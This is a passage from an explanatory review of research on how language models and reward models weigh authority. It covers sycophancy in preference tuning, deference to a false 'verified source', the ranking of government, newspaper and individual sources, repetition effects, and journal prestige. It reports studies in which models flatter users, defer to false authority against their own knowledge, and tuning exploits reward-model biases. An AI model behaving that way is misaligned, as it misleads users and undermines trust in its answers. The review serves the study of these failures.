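Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than the corrections. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest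 reward. As they chose from more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

All of this evidence concerns agreement with users. The formula applies equally to siding with a ministry or a professor, but that goes beyond the paper, which did not measure whether reward models favour such answers. The gap of 0.4 above is a made-up example.

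The remedy for sycophancy is also harder to extend to official guidance. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting the right penalty from the reward for agreeing answers stops tuning from increasing sycophancy, while changing everything else as little as possible. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.4 would hold the share at 50%. But they apply the penalty only where the user is wrong. Doing the same for official guidance would require developers to know when the guidance is wrong. A penalty applied everywhere would also stop the model from learning from raters who had good reason to trust the guidance.

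### Who the raters are and what they can check

Researchers often report little about their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used an AI model to extract what 1,603 papers on language technology reported about 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. The papers gave some indication of raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but mentioned language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. These are academic papers, so the findings don't show how much companies record privately.

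When researchers do describe their raters, the pools can be quite international. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling company paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and they were instructed to follow their own opinions rather than a rulebook. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI systems operate computers, 56% of the annotators came from India and 24% from Nigeria. The vendor generally looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree, and many of the annotators had studied engineering. Their work was not preference tuning, but a similar requirement for preference raters would exclude most people who learned a craft by apprenticeship, whatever country they lived in.

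On most specialist questions, a rater is in the position of Goldman's novice, judging between two confident answers with little time. The rater can at least open the sources an answer cites, and two studies suggest that specialists are more likely than the general public to take account of what they find in them.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 public votes on pairs of answers written by models with web search. The site's users came from 136 countries and judged answers to their own questions. They tended to prefer answers with more citations. On a scale where 0 means no association and 0.2 would turn an even contest into about 55–45, citations that supported the claim scored 0.29 and irrelevant citations scored 0.27. The presence of a citation seems to have mattered much more than its content, though the comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations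 rests on only about 800 conversations, and the associations may not be causal.

In *SciArena* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. The number of citations made little difference (0.04). Supporting citations scored 0.16, while irrelevant or contradictory ones scored −0.15, so these voters did seem to penalise bad references. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pairs, they agreed with the first 82% of the time.

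A preference for citations could make a model defer more to institutions even if raters have no opinion about them. An answer based on ministry guidance can link to a page for every claim, while an answer based on what hill farmers tell one another may have nothing to link to. Neither study tested this, and one result from Search Arena points the other way. After accounting for the number of citations, its users slightly preferred answers that cited technical forums, community blogs and social media, and slightly disliked answers that cited Wikipedia, so the public may like citations without particularly liking established sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles were often too broad or too old for the question.

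Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters reward answers for matching what they already think. If so, the bias should be strongest when the same person asks the question and judges the answers, as in Search Arena. Raters who grew up with the official view of a subject could favour it in the same way. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture, even for agreement with users.

### When models do the rating

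Human raters are expensive, so developers often use language models as judges instead. These judges agree only moderately with experts. The best one that Zhao and colleagues tested picked the researchers' preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, taking account of answer length and content, to see how people and AI judges treat citations. The researchers who had rated the answers slightly preferred those that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. Four AI judges preferred a wide range of sources more strongly, although they could not open any of them.

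Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists of answers to 169 other research questions, leaving the answers unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or giving false publication years reduced all four judges' likelihood of choosing an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Plausible but incorrect past years reduced it more than impossible future ones. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles, which would mislead a reader who tried to check them, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges evidently responded to how references looked, but it is unclear how far they assessed whether the references were valid.

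A prestigious name can also sway a model that has the relevant facts. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a study of biased AI judges, describes an example in which DeepSeek-R1 matched a song about railroads and farmers to a political movement's achievements and correctly chose railroad regulation. When told that a renowned Harvard professor had chosen the abolition of child labour, the model wrote in its reasoning that child labour reform came later, under a different movement, but chose the professor's answer anyway. If a model like this judges training data, answers that defer to professors could earn higher rewards.

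Reward models can also exaggerate human tastes. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models trained on a popular collection of preferences favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper with no new data, argues that raters reward confident answers and penalise admissions of uncertainty. Both tendencies would favour someone who sounds like an expert over someone who speaks plainly and admits doubt.

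Developers can try to correct such biases, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they had scored correctly and found that a user's wrong suggestion changed the outcome in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Removing the part of a model's internal activity associated with agreement cut one of these rates from 36.5% to 16.0% but raised another from 75.6% to 88.7%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can lead tuning to exploit another. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that a reward model still rewarded sycophancy even when it was fitted to choices a model had made according to Anthropic's published constitution, which discourages sycophancy.

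### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether models defer to sources more than to users. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a one-sentence reply. They then repeated each question with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [wrong option]". To separate deference from ignorance, they counted only questions the model had answered correctly without the note.

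In seven of the eight models, the note changed 45% to 88% of those correct answers. Qwen3.5, for example, first answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, then that it is a moon of Saturn. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, changing only 0.6% of its answers. The researchers' software could not interpret about a quarter of Gemini's replies, but Kumar and Chopra consider the result genuine because the same prompts changed answers in every other model.

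In a second comparison, a user made the same false claim, saying "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the wrong option. This time the researchers measured how much each claim increased a model's share of wrong answers. With GPT-OSS, the increase was 79 percentage points when the claim came from the source and 21 when it came from the user. The last column of the table gives the user's effect as a percentage of the source's.

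| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source | User's effect relative to the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None; wrong answers fell slightly |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither had a clear effect |

The contrast was sharpest for Grok and GPT-5.4, which almost entirely resisted a user who claimed expertise but often gave in to an unnamed source. Testing only for sycophancy would have made them look hard to mislead.

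However, the two prompts differed in more than the speaker. The source's claim came before the question and the user's came after it, and "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure". Wording matters, because all five open models were least likely to give in when the note said only that one source suggested the answer might be X.

Some deference to a verified source is reasonable, so not all the flips are obvious mistakes. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 95% sure of Uranus should switch to a source's answer of Saturn only if the source is right more than 95% of the time on such questions. Kumar and Chopra do not report how sure the models were, but the note included no name, evidence or track record to justify that much trust. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found a related problem in which citations made models less accurate, even on claims they would otherwise have judged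 correctly.

The false claim had less influence when it was formatted like a retrieved document, but its effect was still large. Four of the open models gave the wrong answer between 41% and 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 98% when the claim was in an ordinary note. These prompts only imitated a search result, and the models did not run a search.

### Two kinds of deference inside the model

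Kumar and Chopra next asked whether deference to sources and agreement with users depend on the same internal activity. At each layer of a model, that activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for prompts with the source's false claim and subtracted the average for prompts with no claim. The difference is called a direction, and they calculated another the same way for the user's claim. They could then remove one direction from the model's activity while it answered and see whether it deferred less to sources, agreed less with users, or both.

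In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction reduced deference to the source by 78 points but slightly increased agreement with the user.

The separation was less clean in OLMo-3.1. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the user by 34 points and left deference to the source unchanged, but removing the source direction reduced deference to the source by 64 points and agreement with the user by 37. The method yielded little information about the other two open models. In OLMo-2, removing a direction linked to the model's general role as an assistant had much the same effect on source deference as removing the source direction. In Gemma-4,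 none of the directions tested reliably controlled deference.

The source and user directions were nearly parallel in every model where the researchers compared them. Both may mostly encode that someone has endorsed an answer, while the small difference between them encodes who it was. To test how much that difference matters, Kumar and Chopra isolated it and used it to shift the models' activity from the source pattern towards the user pattern, without changing the prompt. They tested Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 on 512 new questions, with the source and the user making the claim in identical words. The shift closed 55% to 61% of the gap between deference to the source and agreement with the user. Shifting the activity the other way increased agreement with the user.

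The two kinds of deference are therefore partly separate, at least in these three models, and a developer who reduces one may leave much of the other in place. A developer could also remove too much deference. Removing a more general authority direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%. Tests of knowledge and arithmetic showed no clear loss, but they were too small to rule out a loss of several points. The researchers did not check whether the model could still learn from a source that was right. If it couldn't, it would also ignore correct information, such as a farmer's good warning.

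### Whether tuning is the cause

Kumar and Chopra tested only finished chat models, not earlier versions from before preference tuning, so their results cannot show which stage of training produced the deference. It could come from pretraining, since a writer who cites a verified source usually accepts its claims. Developers also train models to use the documents and search results they are given, which could teach a model to accept such notes. Preference tuning might have increased the deference, reduced it or had no effect. Some models deferred much more to sources than to users, which would make sense if their developers had trained them to resist users' mistakes but not sources' mistakes, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this. The reason for Gemini's resistance is also unknown.

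Other work at least shows that later training can change how models respond to authority. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes training a model on questions with misleading cues, so that following a cue did not reliably earn reward. The trained model accepted authorities who backed the right answer 89.3% of the time, up from 84.7% before training, although the researchers had worried that it would dismiss experts altogether. This was an improvement in source discernment, which is a model's tendency to change its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones.

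The work of Shapira and colleagues suggests a way to find out what ordinary preference tuning does. Researchers could have a model that has not yet been preference-tuned write answers that accept or reject a named source's claims, some true and some false. They could use the reward model's scores for those answers to predict whether tuning should make the model defer more to that source, then check the prediction by asking the tuned model the same questions. Running the test with a ministry as the source and then with a hill farmer would show whether tuning changes the model's deference to them differently.

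## Governments, newspapers and private individuals: which source wins a disagreement

A model may accept a real ministry's claim over a real farmer's because of what it has learned about that ministry or about the subject, or because it tends to favor ministries in general. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) uses invented facts and invented sources to isolate the general tendency.

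The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing test and made alternative versions with one detail changed. For example, a woman called Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one table and on 14 August 1987 in another. Both dates are plausible, and a model can't have learned the right one in training because she is fictional. The full set contains 7,440 such pairs.

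The researchers put a source's name above each table and asked the model to choose between the two answers. Some sources were government bodies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. Others were newspapers, whose names combined a typical American title with an invented place. The rest were private individuals with common American names and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models came from four families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

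Many models tend to pick whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second. The researchers therefore measured how far the sources changed a model's choice:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

SP stands for source preference, and A is the answer in the table attributed to the first source. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 60% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 80% when the 1986 table is attributed to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

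This measure can understate a model's preference for a source. A model that picks the first table 95% of the time can pick it at most five percentage points more often when that table comes from the registry. Models with stronger position biases did tend to show weaker source preferences.

### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models preferred a table with any of the four kinds of source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 ranked governments and newspapers above private people and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and individuals last. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so if it preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to private people, it preferred governments to private people.

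The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the answer labels or drew less attention to the sources. The rankings of single models varied more, and with one rewording only nine models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Results for individuals also depended on labelling the other table "No source available". When the researchers left that table unlabelled, institutions still had an advantage over it in almost all models, though a smaller one, but an individual's name had mixed effects.

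In another version, the models could say that the question was unanswerable. This would often be the sensible reply, since the tables alone don't settle Sarah Kim's date of birth. Only two models gave that option an average probability above one half, with or without sources. The ranking of sources again held in 11 of the 13 models.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown when choosing between tables, but more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which one it will follow.

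The experiment can't show whether the models trusted governments too much, because neither answer was true. The researchers also matched the government bodies to the subject, which gave them an advantage besides their status. A civil registry gave details about a person, while the private individual had no stated connection to her. Most people would believe a registry over a stranger about a date of birth, with good reason. None of the individuals had the kind of long experience that gave people a reason to listen to the Cumbrian farmers.

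### Popularity, titles and local newspapers

The researchers then compared sources of the same kind. All the models preferred newspapers with a large circulation to those with a small one, and social media users with many followers to those with few. To test whether large numbers alone explained this, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

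Personal characteristics had much weaker effects. Most models slightly preferred people with an academic title to people without one, women to men, and older people to younger ones. Earlier studies found that people tend to consider men more credible, so the models didn't copy the human gender bias.

A weak preference for academic titles seems about right in this test. The titles were "Dr.", "Prof." or "PhD", with no field given, and a doctorate in an unknown subject is little reason to trust someone about a stranger's eye colour. A title may count for more when it suggests relevant knowledge. The models' preferences among scientific journals are a separate matter.

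Most models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or building in question. A local paper is more likely to be right about local facts, so this preference may have been too weak. The location test covered only newspapers, so it doesn't show whether a model would give extra weight to a private person who lives nearby.

### How repetition reverses the order

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn the models' preference for governments. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users in three ways. When two users made the same claim in separate, identical tables, every model preferred the users' claim, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When a single user's table appeared twice, every model again preferred the user, with an average shift of 30 points. When both users' names appeared above one table, the shift was only 6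 points, and the models still preferred the government.

Under Goldman's analysis, repeating one user's claim adds no evidence, while a second user might add some by checking it independently. The models, however, reacted strongly to seeing the same table again and only slightly to learning that another person agreed. They also chose a repeated table with no source over a table from a named source that appeared once.

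Schuster and colleagues warn that this makes models vulnerable to repeated disinformation. Repetition can also help an official body that has made an honest mistake. If many news sites copy a ministry's press release, a model with these tendencies would favour the ministry both because it is an institution and because its claim appears so often. A search system could remove exact copies, but articles that reword the release would be harder to detect.

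Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but it usually didn't restore the original order. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as if each table had appeared only once, and also instructed it to consider the sources' credibility. When a repeated table with no source contradicted a government table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. The improvement also appeared with governments and social media users, although the training had included only newspapers and private people.

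This remedy also teaches a model to keep its original preferences, including any that are mistaken. Before the training, two users who shared one table had barely influenced the model. Afterwards, it treated two users with separate tables more like those who shared one. That is right if one user copied the other. But if two farmers had each watched fenced sheep lose condition, their agreement would be evidence, and a model trained this way might give it too little weight.

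### Real news outlets with known ratings

To test whether models give more weight to more reliable sources, researchers need a measure of reliability. They often use news outlets, because organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate large numbers of them. Human reviewers at these organisations consider factual accuracy and, at NewsGuard, factors such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes. The ratings are themselves expert judgements, but they broadly agree across organisations.

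Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used a score that combines several such ratings. They chose 132 outlets, half with high scores and half with low ones, and each half had equal numbers of little-known, moderately popular and very popular outlets. They ran their test, Learn2Discern, on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, for a total of nearly 670,000 trials.

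Each trial began with a question that had a numerical answer. The questions came from trivia collections, real web searches, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. After the model answered, the researchers told it that a named outlet had given another figure and asked what it thought now. The outlet's figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the true answer. For the number of countries in Africa, which is 54, the possible claims would be 18, 27, 54, 108 and 162. The researchers assigned outlets and claims independently, so a reliable outlet was as likely as an unreliable one to be wrong.

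Source discernment, in this test, is the correlation between how far a model changes its answer and how reliable the outlet is:

$$SD = \rho\left(|P_1 - P_2|,\; R\right)$$

Here $P_1$ is the model's first answer, $P_2$ is its revised answer and R is the outlet's reliability score. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the largest changes always follow the most reliable outlets and 0 if there is no relationship. Users seem to want a high ρ. In a survey of 144 Americans who had used chatbots, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

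The models' scores ranged from 0.019 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers also compared how the same model responded when two outlets made the same claim. The models moved further for the more reliable outlet in 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Popularity had a larger effect than reliability, but both effects were small, with average correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. This fits the preference Schuster and colleagues found for sources with higher circulation and follower counts, and it would put a small but careful publication at a disadvantage.

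Some features of the test make these scores look worse than they are. The models kept their first answer in about 48% of trials. In the paired comparisons, two equal changes count as half a win for each outlet, which pulls the result towards 50%. Also, four of the five possible claims were false, so a model that already knows the answer should ignore them even when they come from the best newspaper. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic, but a model that used reliability well should still have scored clearly above zero.

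Another possible explanation is that the models treated the claims as hearsay, since they had only the user's word that an outlet had made them. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by telling the models that a web search had verified the outlet's statement, or by showing them the statement as a search result. Neither change improved source discernment. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, notes from an unnamed "verified source" changed many answers, so a model can react strongly to a claim of authority without distinguishing between good and bad outlets.

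### What newer models improved, and where they know least

Larger and newer models were generally better at judging the claims themselves. The researchers measured whether models changed their answers more when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. GPT-4o scored 0.08 and GPT-5 scored 0.22. GPT-5 also kept 92% of its correct first answers when an outlet contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

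Source discernment showed no such progress. It rose slightly from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell from 0.06 to 0.032 with GPT-5. The larger model scored higher in two of the four pairs. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against its existing knowledge, while judging an outlet requires knowledge of that outlet.

Judging claims by their content works best when a model has good knowledge of the subject. On the World Bank questions, the models' first answers were 93% more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. The researchers didn't report a matching gap in source discernment, only this gap in the models' knowledge.

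They did find that models made better use of outside claims on question sets where their first answers were already more accurate. The correlation was 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set. If the same is true of countries, models would be worst at using new information about the places they know least, where a resident or a local newspaper would often have the most to add.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

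A model can fail to favour reliable outlets because it can't identify them, or because it can but doesn't use that information. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising their answers, and told the models to change their answers more for more reliable sources.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings, so the models had a moderately good idea of which outlets were reliable. But the size of their changes had a correlation of 0.089 with the outside ratings, which was low, though higher than the average of 0.03 across all the trials.

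The researchers then replaced the outside ratings with the models' own, and the correlation rose to 0.46. The models' answers therefore depended partly on their own ratings, some of which were wrong. The models also applied these ratings inconsistently. A model might rate one outlet at 0.9 and another at 0.3, then shift its answer just as far for both.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and compared their reliability ratings with NewsGuard's. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but were less accurate on the reliable ones, a third of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. The models also disagreed about outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers moderately credible. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable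 and unreliable.

All three models were more likely to call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right, and they tended to overrate centrist and left-leaning outlets. If NewsGuard's ratings are correct, the right-leaning outlets were subject to testimonial discounting. The models had only the homepages and whatever they had learned about the outlets in training, while NewsGuard's reviewers also examined editorial standards and correction policies. When asked which words on the page had influenced their ratings, GPT-4o mini and Llama often listed "local news" for reliable outlets, so a local focus seems to have counted in an outlet's favour.

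Ahdritz and Kleiman give an example of the second failure. They inserted a trivial invented fact into two real news articles, making Colin Powell's shirt yellow in one and pink in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know".

### Why both results can be true

Models followed a stable order of sources in Schuster and colleagues' study but hardly distinguished between good and bad outlets in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B took part in both, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two sources side by side on questions where they had no other knowledge, while Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one outlet at a time, after the model had already given an answer.

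The most important difference is probably that a source's name often shows what kind of source it is. A model can recognize a civil registry as a government body even if it has never heard of the town, but a newspaper's name doesn't show how often the newspaper is right.

Suppose newspapers as a group are right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A model that has learned only this will give every newspaper a likelihood ratio of 3, so a claim from any newspaper will move it from even odds to 75%. If one newspaper is right 90% of the time and another 55%, the model should instead move to 90% for the first and 55% for the second. The model would still rank newspapers sensibly between registries and strangers, but it would show no source discernment among newspapers.

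The same reasoning applies to private individuals. Like the shepherds on the farming forum, a farmer who knows a lot about sheep would get only the low weight that strangers deserve on average.

Ahdritz and Kleiman's results fit this account. When an invented article in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica contradicted an invented post in the style of 4chan, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopaedia's answer 10.3% of the time, and o3, which reasons before answering, failed 1.3% of the time. When the conflict was between the New York Times and Reddit, the figures were 33.8% for GPT-4o and 5.0% for o3. Both models failed less often when the sources were less alike.

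Language models can also defer to a source because it is labelled "expert". Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that a group of human experts, friends or other language models had all agreed on the answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer was right half the time, whichever group gave it. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer to 36.5% of reading questions, 39.0% of multi-step reasoning questions and 63.9% of moral questions. When nine language models were wrong, the figures were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models. In a second experiment, a human, described as either an expert or a friend, disagreed with a language model. The tested models rarely changed their first answers, but when they did, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time and towards the friend only 28% to 40% of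 the time. These results show how much influence the label has, but not that the models were wrong to respond to it, because deferring to nine experts is usually sensible and the models could not know that these experts were right only half the time.

### When models can read the track record

A model has less reason to rely on labels when it can see how often each source has been right. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave this information to 13 models, including some much newer than those in the other studies. In their fictional scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports. The other had been right in four of eight, which is no better than chance, so the model should side with the first.

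The researchers then swapped the two track records and left everything else the same. A model that relied only on track record would switch sources every time, giving a swap effect of 100 percentage points. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which source had the better record.

They also tested repetition. In one comparison, a scenario contained the same report either once or twice. In another, two people made the same claim, based either on one original observation or on two separate ones. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each change moved the model towards the claim.

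| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of repeating a report | Effect of a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | −23.0 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 |

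All six models could identify the source with the better record, but they differed greatly in whether they followed it. GPT-6 Sol followed it every time. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified it, but swapping the sources' records had no effect on its choices. Newer models weren't always better, since swapping the records had a slightly larger effect on Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model in the same family.

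These models handled repetition much better than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested. All six responded more to a separate observation than to a repeated report, and repetition made GPT-6 Sol less likely to accept the claim. But the scenarios stated where each report had come from, which ordinary web pages often don't, so a model that recognised copies here may still miss them in search results.

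Better instructions can help a model use information it already has. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, including the track records, at the end of the scenario, the swap effect in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the same facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points, even though the rule didn't reveal the answer.

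The same instructions barely changed the swap effect in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. They would also be less useful for a source with no written record, since there would be nothing to restate.

### When institutions deserve to win

Schuster and colleagues describe how models rank sources but do not recommend a ranking, because they think no single order is right in every context. They do think trust in institutions is generally good.

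The civil registry shows why giving a government more weight than a private individual is a reasonable starting point. A registry records births as part of its work, and it can check documents and correct its mistakes. A stranger might know Sarah Kim's date of birth or might have made it up. If a hearer knows nothing else about the two sources, giving the registry more weight follows Fricker's rule that credibility should match the evidence. A model that gave every anonymous account as much weight as a public body would also be easy to mislead.

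Schuster and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, companies and other interest groups can lobby institutions or capture them, so that an institution serves the interests it is supposed to regulate. Second, institutions tend to reproduce society's inequalities, including those of race and gender. On such matters, a person from a marginalised group may be more credible than the official view, but the official view can drown them out. A model that always puts institutions first would add to that problem.

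Expertise can reverse the usual order, in which institutions are trusted over individuals. In a study published in 1951, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Oppenheimer had relevant knowledge, while *Pravda* had an obvious interest in what its readers believed.

An institution can also deserve more trust on one question than on another within the same dispute. The government scientists in Cumbria were good sources on radioactive decay but poor ones on fenced sheep, and official secrecy about the 1957 fire was a reason to trust their denials about Sellafield less.

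## Journals and scientists: which parts of science models favour

A scientific journal's name, like a newspaper's, doesn't show how reliable the journal is, so a model has to go by what it has learned about the journal's reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those reputations affect a model's choice between research papers.

### The same paper under different journal names

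The researchers listed ten leading venues in each of five fields, counting conferences as well as journals because computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The twelve models came from six developers and were mostly small, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the direct test, the researchers asked a model which of two venues was better. In the indirect test, they showed it two papers with the same content but different venue names and asked it to choose one. They repeated this for every pair of venues and ranked each venue by the share of comparisons it won. A model that judged only the content would choose each venue about half the time.

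The larger models showed clear preferences and had similar rankings, while the smallest showed almost no preference. The ranking a model gave when asked directly often differed from the ranking implied by its choices, much as Schuster and colleagues found when they asked models which sources were credible.

The models' preferences depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers about health but only 19% for papers about computer vision. This is sensible, because the journal's editors and reviewers know medicine. But some journals also ranked well outside their fields. *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked highest for every subject, and the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist machine translation conference for papers about computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models either favoured prestige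 or lacked information about some of the specialist venues.

The 96% figure shows how consistent the preference was, but not how strong. When two papers have the same content, even a tiny difference in the credibility a model gives them can decide every comparison. The test can't show whether a model would favour a paper in a famous journal over a better paper published elsewhere.

### What training and instructions change

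To look for the origin of these preferences, Khan and colleagues took news outlets as an example and counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not predict the models' rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Counting mentions doesn't separate praise from criticism, so what people write about an outlet may still matter.

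Training after pretraining also affects a model's preferences. Meta and DeepSeek each produced a chat model from the same pretrained base, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained its version to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained its version on reasoning written by a larger model, R1. The two chat models had markedly different preferences.

The researchers also gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

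Instructions worked better when they named something to look for. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price.

### Real papers with swapped prestige

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with papers that differed in content. They wrote 250 research questions in computer science and gave eight models ten real papers for each. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) They then swapped the marks of prestige between well-known and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

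The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. The rate was 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran at their default settings, which can give different answers to the same request. The overall pattern of choices is better evidence. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their own details, but 32.5% after the swap. The share of the least prestigious papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

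Another version of the test found a much weaker effect. The researchers gave some middling papers elite venues, affiliations and h-indices, and several times their real citation counts. The models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

A preliminary experiment with three small models suggested that venue was the strongest cue and that the authors' institutions hardly mattered once the other details were known. A forceful instruction to ignore all prestige and judge only the abstract reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction slightly increased the rate for the three commercial models combined.

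The forceful instruction had a larger effect on the models' explanations, reducing the share that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%. A user who checked the explanations would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

### Which scientists models name

People also ask models for experts by name. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, gave six open models five kinds of request about physicists:

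- the top 5 or top 100 experts in physics
- experts in condensed matter or in physics education
- physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s
- early-career or senior researchers
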